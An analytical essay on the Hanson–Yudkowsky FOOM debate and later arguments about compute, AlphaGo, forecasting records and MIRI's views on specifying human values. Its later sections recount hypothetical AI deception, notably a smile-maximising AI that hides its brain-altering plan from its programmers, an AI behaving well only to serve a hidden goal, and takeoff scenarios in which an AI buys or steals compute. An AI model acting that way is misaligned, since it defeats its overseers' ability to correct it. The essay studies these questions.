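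However, companies no longer publish much about their best models. One commenter wrote in 2023 that nobody outside OpenAI knew how GPT-4 worked. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it hid the model's full reasoning from users and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Hiding the reasoning for that purpose makes sense only if competitors could learn from it, so the secrecy is some evidence that improvements spread easily.

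In that case the secrecy lasted only four months, until DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as o1, and explained its methods. In late 2026 the best models with public weights were still some months behind the best closed ones, and the leading companies also had stronger models that they had not released. Improvements spread, as Hanson expected, but they stay local for months first.

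### Computing power against algorithms

1a3orn thought the importance of computing power was perhaps the central trend in AI since 2012, and that Yudkowsky had missed it. AlexNet, an image-recognition network from that year, combined methods that other people had invented, but it stood out for its size. Its developers used graphics chips, which let them train a much larger network in about a week. Its error rate was 15.3%, more than ten percentage points lower than that of the next best entry in the competition. Hanson had written in 2011 that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to run old methods with more computation, which describes AlexNet very well.

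One commenter considered what researchers in 2008 could have done with either modern chips or the 2017 paper on transformers, along with some other documentation. The commenter thought that with the chips, they would still have needed many years to get to GPT-3. With the paper, they would have made a lot of progress on the hardware they had, and might have trained GPT-J, a small language model from 2021, in under a year. 1a3orn admitted that the paper would probably have been more useful.

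The claim about GPT-J is easy to check roughly. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. GPT-J has about 6 billion parameters and trained on about 400 billion tokens:

6 × (6 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.4 × 10²² operations

Roadrunner, the fastest supercomputer in 2008, performed about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so it would have needed at least five months. The commenter's guess is reasonable if someone could have used Roadrunner at near full speed. But Roadrunner was far more powerful than the desktop that Yudkowsky thought could run a human-level mind, and GPT-J is far below human level.

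The comments also include attempts to measure the contributions of algorithms and computing power. OpenAI estimated that better algorithms cut the computing operations needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2020. If the computing power used in the largest training runs doubled every six months, it grew about 65,000-fold over the same eight years. Multiplying the two gives a total gain of nearly 3 million-fold. Algorithms supplied about a quarter of that gain on a logarithmic scale, which is the fair way to divide up a product.

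A commenter thought even this estimate overstated the contribution of algorithms, because it covers only one task and one measure of the resources used. Another cited computer vision research in which the computing power used grew about fourfold a year, while the amount needed for a given result fell by between 1.3-fold and tenfold a year. Given that range, either computing power or algorithms could have contributed more. Computing power was important under all of these estimates, so Yudkowsky did underrate it. But they leave open whether it mattered more than algorithms, which was the question 1a3orn set out to score.

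#### Small models

Several commenters counted small, efficient models in Yudkowsky's favor. One asked whether it was a win for algorithms if a new model matched one ten times its size after a tenth of the training computation. Another noted that people could already run a language model on a laptop, which suggests that thinking takes little computation once someone has found the right algorithm.

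1a3orn was not persuaded, because the models that could run on a laptop in 2023 were much worse than GPT-4 and couldn't keep learning. Yudkowsky had also talked about human-level minds running on 2008 desktops, which were far weaker than those laptops.

The complaint about quality has since weakened. OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, and the company reported that its performance on common tests was similar to that of o3-mini, a reasoning model released about six months earlier. Epoch AI (September 2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about thirteenfold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than eighteen months later, it cost 0.04 cents, or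 750 times less.

Chips do not get thirteen times cheaper in a year, so most of this fall in price must come from better training, smaller models, more efficient software and perhaps lower profit margins. This is good evidence that algorithms, broadly defined, are important. It's weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's picture of a small team that finds the right algorithm and needs little hardware, because developers usually reach a new level of ability with a large, expensive model and then make that ability cheaper to provide, often by distilling that model.

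Yudkowsky had already told Ngo in 2021 that recent results depended on huge computing power because of the "cognitive limitations of the researchers rather than a basic fact about computer science". 1a3orn mocked this as the most Yudkowskian possible response to the evidence. The explanation is consistent with Yudkowsky's 2008 remark about desktops, which assumed a designer who understood intelligence well. If researchers' ignorance makes AI expensive, the cost of a fixed ability should keep falling as they learn more, and so far it has. But the many small improvements Hanson expected would also lower costs, so the falling prices don't favour either man's account of where the savings come from.

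1a3orn thought Yudkowsky might have changed his mind somewhat, because Yudkowsky had called for international limits on large clusters of chips. Someone who believed that algorithms were the key to AGI should worry that such limits would push researchers to look for better algorithms. But that person could still support the limits to slow down existing dangerous projects, so Yudkowsky's support for them is slight evidence that he changed his mind.

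### Emulation, Cyc and the number of insights

Both of Yudkowsky's wins look at least as secure in 2026 as they did in 2023. The blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* had already remarked that machine learning had progressed much faster than brain uploading, which made Hanson's position less relevant than in 2008. In 2024, neuroscientists published the first complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with some 86 billion in a human brain. An emulation also needs more than a wiring diagram.

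Cyc still had customers in 2023, and 1a3orn conceded that its owners had a point in advertising conclusions that people could audit. Since then, language models have begun to produce mathematical proofs that a separate program can check line by line. These proofs provide some of the reliability that attracted people to Cyc, without millions of facts typed in by hand.

One commenter rejected nearly every verdict, arguing that language models were commercial toys that could not reason or set goals. The commenter thought hand-written AI in the style of Cyc was the slow but correct path, so the success of neural networks was not evidence about the 2008 debate. 1a3orn also had some doubts that predicting text would lead to AGI, but replied that speech recognition, image recognition and game playing had also needed more and more computing power. By late 2026, systems built on language models were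 proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so very little of the commenter's objection still holds.

The question about insights is still hard to score. A commenter who disagreed with 1a3orn offered to bet that within two or three years a system would match GPT-4's performance and efficiency with "extremely simple" code, and with no more than two real insights separating it from GPT-3. Another commenter turned this into a prediction market with a 2026 deadline. DeepSeek-V3 matched GPT-4 in December 2024 on a much smaller budget, but its developers described many changes to the network, the number format and the training software, which seems to fit Hanson's view. The result seems closer to Yudkowsky's view for R1, which DeepSeek released a month later, because training a model to reason by rewarding correct answers is a single simple idea with large effects.

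R1 also makes the verdict on human knowledge less clear. DeepSeek trained an early version to reason through practice alone, without human examples of reasoning, but the underlying model had already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing.

### How much the weights matter

1a3orn gave no numerical weights, but said that the emulation result is only a small point for Yudkowsky and that computing power should count for a little more than Cyc. The table turns these remarks into weights for the five questions that 1a3orn found relatively easy to judge. Each man's points are the sum of the weights of the questions he wins.

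| Weighting | Cyc | Emulation | Exchanging content | Spreading improvements | Computing power | Hanson | Yudkowsky |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All equal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Following 1a3orn's remarks | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 13 | 6 |
| Sharing counted once, not twice | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| As above, but Yudkowsky wins on exchanging content | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

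Hanson wins comfortably in the second row, and Cyc would need a weight of 11 for Yudkowsky to tie. This agrees with 1a3orn's comment that someone who weighted Cyc "a ton" might score the two equally. The two questions about sharing depend on the same convergence of designs, and halving their weight for that reason cuts Hanson's lead from seven points to three. If the commenters are also right about exchanging content, Yudkowsky leads by one.

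If the question about insights were added with a weight of 4, the winner would depend on how one vague phrase is read. Hanson would win the last row 11 to 8 if the question is about the work needed to build AI, and Yudkowsky would win it 12 to 7 if the question is about simple designs.

The result also depends on the list of questions. One commenter thought only two results were unambiguous by 2023: Yudkowsky had the advantage on short timelines and general-purpose designs, and Hanson had it on computing power, massive investment and large projects that sell to the world. That makes a draw, although the book gives little support for crediting Yudkowsky with short timelines. He wrote in 2013 that neither he nor anyone else knew which decade AI would arrive in (page 682).

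A reviewer of the post took such disagreements as a bad sign for the predictions. The reviewer wrote that if people still seriously dispute how a prediction turned out after its time has passed, "it might have been astrology the whole time." Astrologers, in the reviewer's account, are skilled at writing things that later look like correct predictions, which is a different skill from forecasting.

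The comparison fits the argument over insights, where neither man specified how large an insight has to be, but not the argument over Cyc, on which almost everyone agrees. Some disputes also come from the evidence rather than the wording. Hanson and Yudkowsky were fairly clear about algorithms and hardware, but researchers still find it hard to separate the effects of algorithms from those of hardware.

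1a3orn took the scores as support for Hanson's rule of relying on ideas that had already made successful predictions. Economics had led Hanson to expect standard designs and spreading improvements, while Yudkowsky's expectations about computing power came from his own interpretation of human evolution and mostly failed. This is partly fair, but Hanson also extrapolated technology trends to conclude that emulation would come first, and he trusted an experienced AI researcher's judgment about Cyc. Both seemed like tested guides at the time. With so few questions, the record supports his rule only mildly.

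### FOOM is still unscored

1a3orn considered only predictions that events could test before superintelligence arrived, so none of the verdicts is about FOOM itself, which was the main disagreement. Hanson's narrow win on side questions therefore can't refute Yudkowsky's thesis, and the opposite result wouldn't have confirmed it.

The score is also weak evidence about the danger from AI. 1a3orn noted that Hanson put the chance of doom below 1% and Yudkowsky put it above 99%. Commenters objected that the two meant different things by "doom". One recalled Hanson giving about a 30% chance that humans would be extinct within a year of human-level AI. Another pointed out that Hanson expects AI to replace humanity eventually and does not regard this as a disaster.

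Some of the side questions do bear on FOOM. An AI that needed only better algorithms could improve overnight in a basement, but one that needs much more computing power has to buy, steal or build the hardware, which takes longer and gives people a chance to notice. The evidence on computing power therefore makes the most extreme version of Yudkowsky's scenario less likely. It is less relevant to an AI that begins inside a company with an enormous data centre, a possibility he allowed for in 2013.

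The evidence on sharing depends heavily on the pace of progress. Suppose rivals take four months to copy an advance, as DeepSeek did with o1. If AI ability doubles every six months, the leader is about 1.6 times as capable as its rivals. If ability doubles every week, the same delay covers about seventeen doublings and makes the leader roughly 130,000 times as capable. Copying has been fast enough to keep companies close at the speeds seen so far, but it would have to become much faster to do the same in a takeoff like the one Yudkowsky described.

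## Later claims about who won, compared with the transcripts

Hanson and Yudkowsky had each claimed to be ahead well before 1a3orn scored their debate. Within days of the live debate in 2011, Hanson wrote that he had "won" in the sense of gaining more votes from the audience (Hanson and Yudkowsky, p. 493), but both men lost votes. Beforehand, 45 people agreed that whoever starts an intelligence explosion will quickly control far more of the new world than the first farmers or industrialists did, and 40 disagreed. Afterwards, 32 agreed, 33 disagreed, and more people were undecided. Hanson gave the result little weight because he thought contrarians usually win such votes.

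Yudkowsky's claims are more serious because he based them on what AI systems had since done. Checking them requires knowing what each man had said beforehand.

### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned entirely by playing against itself and became superhuman in three days. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took this as evidence for his side. He argued that the program played better because it discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go. As he understood Hanson, the need for such knowledge would stop an AI from improving rapidly in many fields at once. He also argued that DeepMind had pulled far ahead of everyone else with a simple design, while Hanson expected AI to need many specialised parts from many companies.

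Hanson replied that computer science already had simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. He had doubted a different claim, that one small system could outdo the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. He thought this would take complicated combinations of tools, in which the details matter much more than the overall design.

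The debate volume supports Hanson, at least from 2011. When Yudkowsky said in the live debate that one team often gets far ahead of the others, Hanson answered, "Way ahead on a relatively narrow thing" (p. 487). Days later he wrote that the issue was the power of undiscovered insights into thinking in general, as opposed to thinking about particular topics (p. 494). He therefore stated his exception for narrow tools six years before AlphaGo Zero. His 2008 remark that most insights have a small scope (p. 144) is compatible with the exception but doesn't show that he already held it.

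The exception is generous, though. Yudkowsky joked in 2011 that he was only imagining a team getting ahead on the "relatively narrow, single technology of intelligence". If every program short of AGI counts as narrow, no such program can be evidence against Hanson's view. In 2017, however, Hanson wrote that the best evidence would be the complexity of the strongest broad systems, even if they were far below human level. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* lists other things that would influence him, including large, lumpy innovations and evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains.

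Yudkowsky's summary of his own position matches the text less well. In the version on MIRI's website he wrote, "I said, 'Human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap.'" The copy that 1a3orn quotes has "I was like" in place of "I said", which sounds much more like a paraphrase. The first half is close to what he said in the 2011 debate, where he called the human brain "a completely crap design" (p. 470). But he also twice described an AI that gets human knowledge by downloading it from the internet (pp. 453–454 and 478). This suggests that he thought the knowledge was useful and that a fast learner could get it easily. The debate at best leaves open whether he also thought an AI could do without it.

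#### What language models did to the argument

Yudkowsky expected the objection that Go is unusual because a computer can produce its own practice games. AlphaGo Zero played about 4.9 million of them in three days of training, and a person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to match that. He answered that Hanson's defenders would now need the "new" assumption that the world contains many facts that even a very fast thinker struggles to discover, that people have collected these facts over centuries, and that AIs can't absorb them quickly. He suggested writing this assumption down and watching for evidence against it.

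Hanson had already stated much of the assumption in 2011, when he said that a box in a basement that had to "rediscover the entire world" would stay far behind people unless it could inherit what they already had (p. 443).

Language models have since supported one part of the assumption and refuted another. They learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* notes that Google's PaLM 2 paper credits more people for the data than for the architecture. So Hanson was right that broadly capable AIs would inherit human knowledge. But they absorb in months what people took centuries to write down, so the need for that knowledge is a weak barrier to rapid progress. Yudkowsky was also partly right to picture an AI reading the internet, but he imagined that programmers would first build a mind that could understand what it read, whereas language models became capable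 by reading.

Hanson's test of complexity gives a mixed result too. A language model is mostly one large network with a simple training goal, yet it can translate, write programs and answer questions about law. This counts against his 2017 claim that most problems need complicated combinations of tools. He could reply that the complexity is in what the network has learned, since he said in 2011 that a million little pieces of architecture would really be content (p. 455). If "content" is defined that broadly, it is hard to see what a trained network could do that would count against him. In 2017 he also repeated an estimate that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress, and that now looks far too long.

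### The missing "Car Design Cortex"

Yudkowsky made a broader claim in his first conversation with Ngo, in September 2021. He said Hanson "did not think something like GPT-3 should exist", because Hanson expected AIs to need separate training in many fields. Yudkowsky remembered countering that humans have a visual cortex and a cerebellar cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", and still design cars. He said GPT-3 had turned out to be simpler and more general than the systems he had argued for. He concluded that reality lay beyond his own position, in the direction away from Hanson's.

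1a3orn searched the debate volume for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and did not find the argument. Parts of it appear in the 2011 transcript. Yudkowsky said the cerebral cortex has fifty-two major areas on each side, which didn't look all that complicated to him (p. 444). He asked why, if intelligence was a bundle of separate skills, there weren't twenty species that were each good at something different (p. 481). When Hanson again compared intelligence to New York City, Yudkowsky said it was more like a car, a machine with a function (p. 487). Someone recalling the debate ten years later could easily have combined these passages, but this is a guess.

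His other posts from 2008 contain the same idea with different examples. In late October, about two weeks before his exchange with Hanson began, he wrote that bees build hives and beavers build dams, while a human can watch both and then build a dam with a honeycomb structure. That post is about how general human intelligence is, but it doesn't mention cars or a missing brain area. He may also have used the car example in a comment that the book leaves out or in conversation, since Hanson told the 2011 audience that the two had talked a lot. He therefore did state in 2008 that people can do things evolution never prepared them for, but the car argument remains unconfirmed.

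In a 2002 paper, Yudkowsky described general intelligence as a complex system of specialised, interdependent processes, organised on five levels. Nothing in that description suggests a system as simple as one large network that predicts text. In 2021 he said that reality had been more extreme than his own argument, which isn't really a claim to have predicted such a system. 1a3orn's post goes further than his words when it summarises him as claiming to have predicted that simple architectures would generalise very well. The 2002 paper would contradict that stronger claim if anyone made it for him.

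The transcripts partly support his account of Hanson. In 2011 Hanson doubted that there could be a "generically smart thing" that isn't smart about anything in particular (p. 480). He also thought that people's mental abilities could be correlated without there being a central ability that a machine could be given. Someone with these views would have been surprised by how many tasks GPT-3 learned from a single kind of training. But the views don't amount to a prediction that nothing like GPT-3 could exist, and GPT-3 does know many particular things.

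#### More than one axis

The claim that reality turned out to be even further from Hanson's position than Yudkowsky's was also depends on placing the whole disagreement on a single line. GPT-3 was closer to Yudkowsky's position in its simplicity and generality, but closer to Hanson's in needing large amounts of computing power and human writing.

Yudkowsky treated the computing power differently when he discussed it again with Ngo on 14 September. He said that "throwing 10,000 TPUs at something" (TPUs are Google's AI chips) and getting progress was not a familiar idea when he was arguing with Hanson. He counted it as an early failure of Hanson's arguments that AI wouldn't improve quickly. Ngo said it looked more like an early success for them. Progress was quick, but Hanson had written in 2011 that future superintelligences would get their abilities mainly from "vast mental content and computational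 resources" (p. 498). The success of large-scale computing also fits that statement, which anyone counting it against Hanson has to take into account.

Yudkowsky blamed his mistake partly on people "nodding along very seriously" to Hanson. He said he had let them influence him and had not considered how reality might differ from his view in the direction away from Hanson's. He presumably meant blog readers, because the audience at the live debate had leaned slightly towards him beforehand.

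### Whether AlphaGo should have surprised Christiano

In LessWrong comments in late 2021, Yudkowsky wrote that AlphaGo and its successors had surprised people who held "the Hansonian viewpoint", which he considered a form of gradualism. He thought their earlier writing made this clear. Christiano, who held another form of gradualism, took the remark as a claim about his own view. He complained that Yudkowsky kept saying reality was full of jumps that should surprise him, but avoided betting on future ones. Christiano offered to bet on "literally anything at all" and let Yudkowsky choose the subject.

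Christiano argued that AlphaGo's victory was less of a jump than it looked. Go players measure differences in strength in "stones". By his account, programs improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015 and reached the level of a strong amateur by 2012. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui was four or five stones better, with one of those stones coming from more powerful hardware. That left it one or two stones below the best humans. On these figures, programs following the old trend would have reached the world champion's level in about 2018, and AlphaGo reached it in 2016. Christiano conceded that the larger jump came afterwards, with AlphaGo Zero.

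Nick Bostrom wrote in 2014 that Go programs improving by about one amateur grade a year might beat the champion in about a decade. By that estimate, AlphaGo's win came about eight years early. Bostrom and Christiano used nearly the same rate of progress, so most of the disagreement is about how much the programs still had to improve.

None of this shows what Christiano expected in advance. *Takeoff speeds* appeared in 2018, after both AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero, so it can't show whether either would have surprised him. His graph of Go progress dates from 2014, but plotting past results is different from predicting that the trend will continue. Yudkowsky's claim about Christiano is therefore *left open*. His claim about Hanson is weaker than he thought, because Hanson had already allowed for narrow successes.

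Yudkowsky distrusted measures chosen in hindsight, and thought gradualists would be able to find a smooth one even for the end of the world. Christiano answered that the possible measures should give them plenty to bet on, because if Yudkowsky believed in sudden jumps, he should think each graph that might plausibly stay smooth was less likely to do so than Christiano did. This seems right for measures that people can name in advance, but it doesn't help with one that nobody thinks of until later.

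#### The 20% forecast

AlphaGo surprised Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2017 that he had lost money betting against the speed of its improvement. In the 2021 conversations, he recalled that superforecasters, people with unusually good results in forecasting tournaments, had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee Sedol, and that he had not disagreed.

A reader found that on 8 March 2016, the day before the first game, AlphaGo's chance of winning was put at 65% on the forecasting site Good Judgment Open and 64% on Metaculus, another forecasting site. Yudkowsky replied that neither site was limited to superforecasters, and he linked to a superforecaster's low forecast that he might have read at the time. He said this could be a false memory. The reader noted that more than 80% of the forecasters on Metaculus had put AlphaGo's chance above 20%.

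Another reader suspected that Yudkowsky had the wrong match in mind. DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui in January 2016, and many people changed their forecasts then. If the reader was right, AlphaGo did surprise people, but a few months earlier than Yudkowsky remembered. The timing hardly matters for his argument about sudden progress, but it matters a great deal for his conclusion that superforecasters had failed on AlphaGo.

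### Garfinkel and the argument over deference

Yudkowsky also wrote in the 2021 comments that he had come off better than Hanson "compared to the way that history went". In June 2022 the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel published a post arguing that people gave too much weight to Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk, and used the 2008 debate as part of his evidence. One commenter was amazed that anybody could look at ten years of deep learning and think it strongly vindicated Hanson.

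Garfinkel replied that he didn't want to defend Hanson's performance as a whole. He called Cyc a dead end and thought Hanson had expected too much from having many different modules. But he considered Hanson closer to the truth about the importance of computing power and data. He also thought Yudkowsky never had good enough arguments to be confident that a small team with mid-2000s computers could find some deep insights and build, in a basement, an AI that takes over the world.

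Yudkowsky did make the prediction that Garfinkel criticised, and Garfinkel's summary of the debate is one of the few later ones that need hardly any correction. Yudkowsky opened the 2011 debate with almost exactly the basement scenario that Garfinkel describes (p. 436), and at the end he said he expected the first working AI to run on "a 2 GHz processor" (p. 491), about as fast as an ordinary laptop's at the time. He did allow that the AI might then buy or steal much more computing power (p. 478).

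The commenter also argued that Yudkowsky deserved credit because so many researchers had moved towards his view of the danger. Garfinkel answered with an example. Suppose someone says in 2020 that there is a 50% chance of nuclear war within five years, and after Russia invades Ukraine most people raise their estimates, though these remain closer to zero than to 50%. The early warning may have contained a valuable insight, but it doesn't follow that the person who gave it was better calibrated than those who raised their estimates later. Garfinkel wanted people to give Yudkowsky's views no more weight than those of the next dozen people they might listen to, but not to ignore him.

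Some readers denied that either debater could be said to have won without scored forecasts. One answered Yudkowsky's claim about Hanson with "Log score or it didn't happen", meaning that only numerical probabilities, graded by a fixed rule, count as a track record. A defender of Yudkowsky then noticed that the same reader had shared Garfinkel's post, which criticised predictions that were also unscored. The reader replied that when someone boasts of having done well, people may still point out that person's old statements that seem wrong. That is fair, but the same standard applies to both debaters, and a list of only Yudkowsky's mistakes can't show that Hanson did better.

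### Memory and summary

Yudkowsky began his 2017 account of Hanson's position with "As I recall and as I understood", and his recollection was fairly good. Hanson did say that architecture matters less than accumulated content, and that humans overtook chimpanzees mainly by accumulating culture (pp. 446–447 and 495). But Yudkowsky left out Hanson's exception for narrow tools, which made AlphaGo Zero look like a much bigger problem for Hanson than it was.

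Readers of the post learn of the exception only if they follow its link to Hanson's reply, and few will check either account against a debate hundreds of pages long. Yudkowsky knew about this problem by November 2021. In a note to his first log with Ngo, he wrote that summaries were plausibly a major way for such a sprawling dialogue to spread.

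## 2023: the dispute over whether MIRI changed its argument about human values

In an October 2023 post, Matthew Barnett claimed that MIRI's writers had treated producing a usable function for human values as a hard problem. He meant one that takes a description of any outcome and rates how good it is about as well as an ordinary person could. His charge was narrower than many readers thought, since he did not claim that MIRI had expected AI to fail to understand human values.

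Barnett argued that GPT-4 came close to providing such a function, and that MIRI should therefore consider alignment somewhat easier than it had before. Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger replied, but Barnett complained that all three had responded to a claim he had been careful not to make.

### Knowing, specifying and acting

Suppose an AI controls the rescue equipment at a burning building, and a man outside wants it to bring out his mother. The AI *knows* what he values if its picture of the world includes the fact that he wants her alive and unhurt. That knowledge may not help him, because the AI could lie about it or keep it to itself.

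People have a *specification* of his values if they can extract that knowledge in a usable form. They could then describe any plan, such as a firefighter leading her downstairs or an explosion throwing her clear, and get the rating he would give it.

The AI *acts* on his values if it chooses the firefighter because that is better for her. An AI that rates both plans correctly might still choose the explosion if its goal is to get her away from the building as fast as possible.

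Barnett's argument was about specifying human values. He agreed that MIRI had always expected extra difficulty in getting an AI to care about them, and his post did not claim that GPT-4 did. He went further in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*. He thought GPT-4 might understand morality without caring about it, but he found this less plausible than the simple explanation that its good behaviour generalises well. He added that good generalisation would not by itself make smarter-than-human AI easy to align.

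### What MIRI's writers had said before

Both sides cite the essay that introduced the burning building example, Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). It imagines an "Outcome Pump", a device that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. A man wants to save his mother from the burning building, but the device doesn't understand English, so he uses a photo of her to specify that she should end up as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concluded, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

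Barnett took the essay to mean that the problem is to extract all the judgments a person would make and put them into the wish. Yudkowsky replied that he had been describing how much would have to go into an AI's preferences, which is different from what the AI can predict. In a note added to the essay in May 2024, he pointed out that the Outcome Pump isn't an AI, so the story can't be about what AIs fail to understand. That is correct, but it doesn't answer Barnett, who had never claimed the story was about that.

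Barnett also cited a 2016 paper by Soares on value learning, or getting an AI to learn what people value. Soares wrote that "safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this a fairly realistic depiction of AI. He then said that most of the critical work lay in designing a good process for learning values and connecting the AI's planning to the result. On Arbital, a wiki Yudkowsky used to explain alignment, Barnett found the claim that building a good AI is hard "because niceness requires a lot of work to specify".

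Soares and Bensinger cited some of the same texts in reply. Soares pointed to the abstract of his 2016 paper, where he wrote that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them. Bensinger argued that the sentence about extracting preferences described a different task from answering moral questions. As he read it, programmers would have to find the part of an AI's world model that represents what people want, connect it to the AI's own goals, and keep the connection working as the model changed. The paper's example is an AI that values diamonds and recognises them by their carbon atoms. If it later adopts a physics of protons, neutrons and electrons, it may find no carbon atoms in its model and so have no reason to prefer one outcome to another.

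They also disagreed about a story in a 2016 talk by Yudkowsky. In the story, programmers build an AI to produce smiles. It asks whether it may inject people with heroin, and they forbid drugs. As the AI becomes smarter, it thinks of altering people's brains so that they make their own opiates, realises that the programmers would object, and keeps quiet. Bensinger stressed that this AI speaks English and understands its programmers well enough to deceive them, while Barnett stressed that the programmers caused the problem by specifying the wrong goal. Both are right about the story, because the AI knows what people want but still pursues a badly specified goal.

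Bensinger conceded that MIRI's use of "value specification" had probably been confusing. He said MIRI adopted the term in 2014 for the part of alignment that would remain if people could get an AI to reliably maximise something simple, such as diamonds. MIRI had considered this a "smallish but nontrivial" part of the problem. He did not think MIRI had ever considered a function like Barnett's important.

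The old texts support Barnett's narrow point. Soares's 2017 talk in particular makes it hard to argue that MIRI thought the only difficulty was making an AI care about human values. The texts give less support to the conclusion Barnett drew from this point, because none of the passages he quoted addresses how much easier alignment would become if a machine could judge outcomes as well as an ordinary person.

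#### Language came earlier than MIRI expected

Barnett suspected that MIRI had considered specification hard partly because it expected AI to understand language only shortly before AGI, too late for that ability to be used for alignment. He cited an old comment thread in which someone had written that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky had answered "Well said." Another reader noted that the commenter had compared the step from understanding English to controlling Earth's destiny with the few decades between the first chess programs and those that beat grandmasters, so the remark is compatible with a fairly long gap.

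Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected models as good at language as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before AI could match people in general science. But he denied that this undermined their case for pessimism, since their belief that alignment was hard had never depended on AI being bad at language. Yudkowsky thought the central role of language models slightly improved the chances of success, because people might be able to make an AI do its thinking in readable sentences. He thought this mattered much less than the rise of deep learning, whose systems are very hard to understand from the inside.

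### How good the specification has to be

Soares did not dispute that GPT-4 could nearly match ordinary people's moral judgment. He said the hard part was "singling out concepts that are robustly worth optimizing for", and that ordinary people could not do this directly either.

An example shows why the standard might be higher for an AI. Suppose a function rates nearly every plan correctly, but one plan in a million is terrible and gets a perfect score. Someone who uses the function to choose among ten plans has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of seeing such a plan. An AI that searches a billion plans will find about a thousand, and if no good plan gets a perfect score, it will choose one of them.

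Barnett thought this higher standard was unreasonable and inconsistent with MIRI's own essays. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky had written of "all the judgments you would make", which are an ordinary person's judgments. Yudkowsky had also said he would rather try enhancing human intelligence than building AGI, and Barnett noted that enhanced humans wouldn't have superhuman moral judgment. Bensinger would have been satisfied with an AI that safely built brain-emulation technology and then shut itself down, without having to solve hard ethical problems, and he did not defend a need for superhuman judgment.

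One commenter suggested that by "human values" Barnett meant what people say when asked what they value or would do, while MIRI meant what people would endorse after ideal reflection, with more knowledge and better arguments. GPT-4 can report what people say, but working out what they would endorse after reflection might require it to come up with new moral ideas, which the commenter thought was about as hard as original science.

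This explains much of the confusion, though Yudkowsky's essay contains both meanings. A few paragraphs after "all the judgments you would make", he wrote that the only safe genie is one to which you can say, "I wish for you to do what I should wish for." Barnett accepted that Yudkowsky's most ambitious plans required the ideal kind of values, but pointed out that Yudkowsky had recommended starting with an AI built for a limited task, and that the Arbital pages described even this narrower specification as hard. Barnett thought GPT-4 was clear progress on that problem.

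Bensinger asked what consulting GPT-4 added, since an AI could already consult a person. A commenter answered that a language model can rate far more behaviour during training than people can, and Barnett also valued it mainly as a source of training feedback. This makes feedback easier to get, which is a real benefit, but it doesn't make the feedback more accurate than the judgments it imitates.

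When the argument resumed in 2024, Yudkowsky agreed that a perfect function for human values might simplify some approaches to alignment. He thought those approaches would still fail because nobody knew how to get an AI to aim at anything in particular. He and Barnett therefore disagreed mostly about how much of the alignment problem consists of specifying human values.

#### Why acting might be harder than knowing

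Bensinger argued that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs but not when it has bad goals. An AI that reasons badly about people will probably also reason badly about chemistry, so training for accuracy tends to correct the bad reasoning. Such training doesn't tend to correct indifference to people, because an AI can be an excellent chemist without caring about them.

1a3orn, who had scored the 2008 debate earlier that year, replied that developers decide what training rewards. If half the training examples reward good behaviour, training penalises bad behaviour just as it penalises false beliefs. Bensinger answered that an AI with some unrelated goal, such as calculating digits of pi, might behave well because it believed this would serve its goal, so training would have nothing to correct. Another commenter asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences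 and doesn't share them. Without a test for that, GPT-4's good behaviour can't show which side was right about its goals.

### Barnett's request for a prediction

Barnett asked Soares to name something people can do in moral reasoning that models still wouldn't be able to do by, say, 2028. He also offered to bet that AI would soon distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as people do.

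Soares doubted the request would make sense once they had cleared up their misunderstanding, but he eventually answered. He did not expect the next models, if trained only on text from before 1990, to work out for themselves how to give a superintelligence good goals. In particular, he did not expect them to think of having it pursue what people would want on reflection. He said this only loosely tested the ability he had in mind.

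The test isn't very useful for readers either, because it requires a model that developers have little commercial reason to build and because it measures originality more than moral judgment. MIRI's older texts mostly did not explain why a model like GPT-4 would be little help, as Yudkowsky admitted. If they had, MIRI would not need to make a new prediction. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had predicted GPT-4, so he had no disclaimer from before its release to show, but he was sure he would have given the right answer if asked.

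### The 2008 debate

Yudkowsky came closest to this subject in the debate with Hanson on 11 December 2008, in the post *What I Think, If Not Why* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, beginning on p. 402). The post includes his views on Friendly AI, his name for an AI with safe and beneficial values. He wrote, "English sentences like 'make people happy' cannot describe the values of a Friendly AI." He then added a separate difficulty: "Testing is not sufficient to guarantee that values have been successfully transmitted."

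The remark about English sentences supports Barnett, because it concerns how to describe values, not whether an AI would care about them. But Yudkowsky meant ideal values, and GPT-4 did not solve the problem of specifying those. He insisted that programmers, instead of giving the AI their own list of good things, should have it work out what the whole human species would agree on after reflection and then replace its own code with the result.

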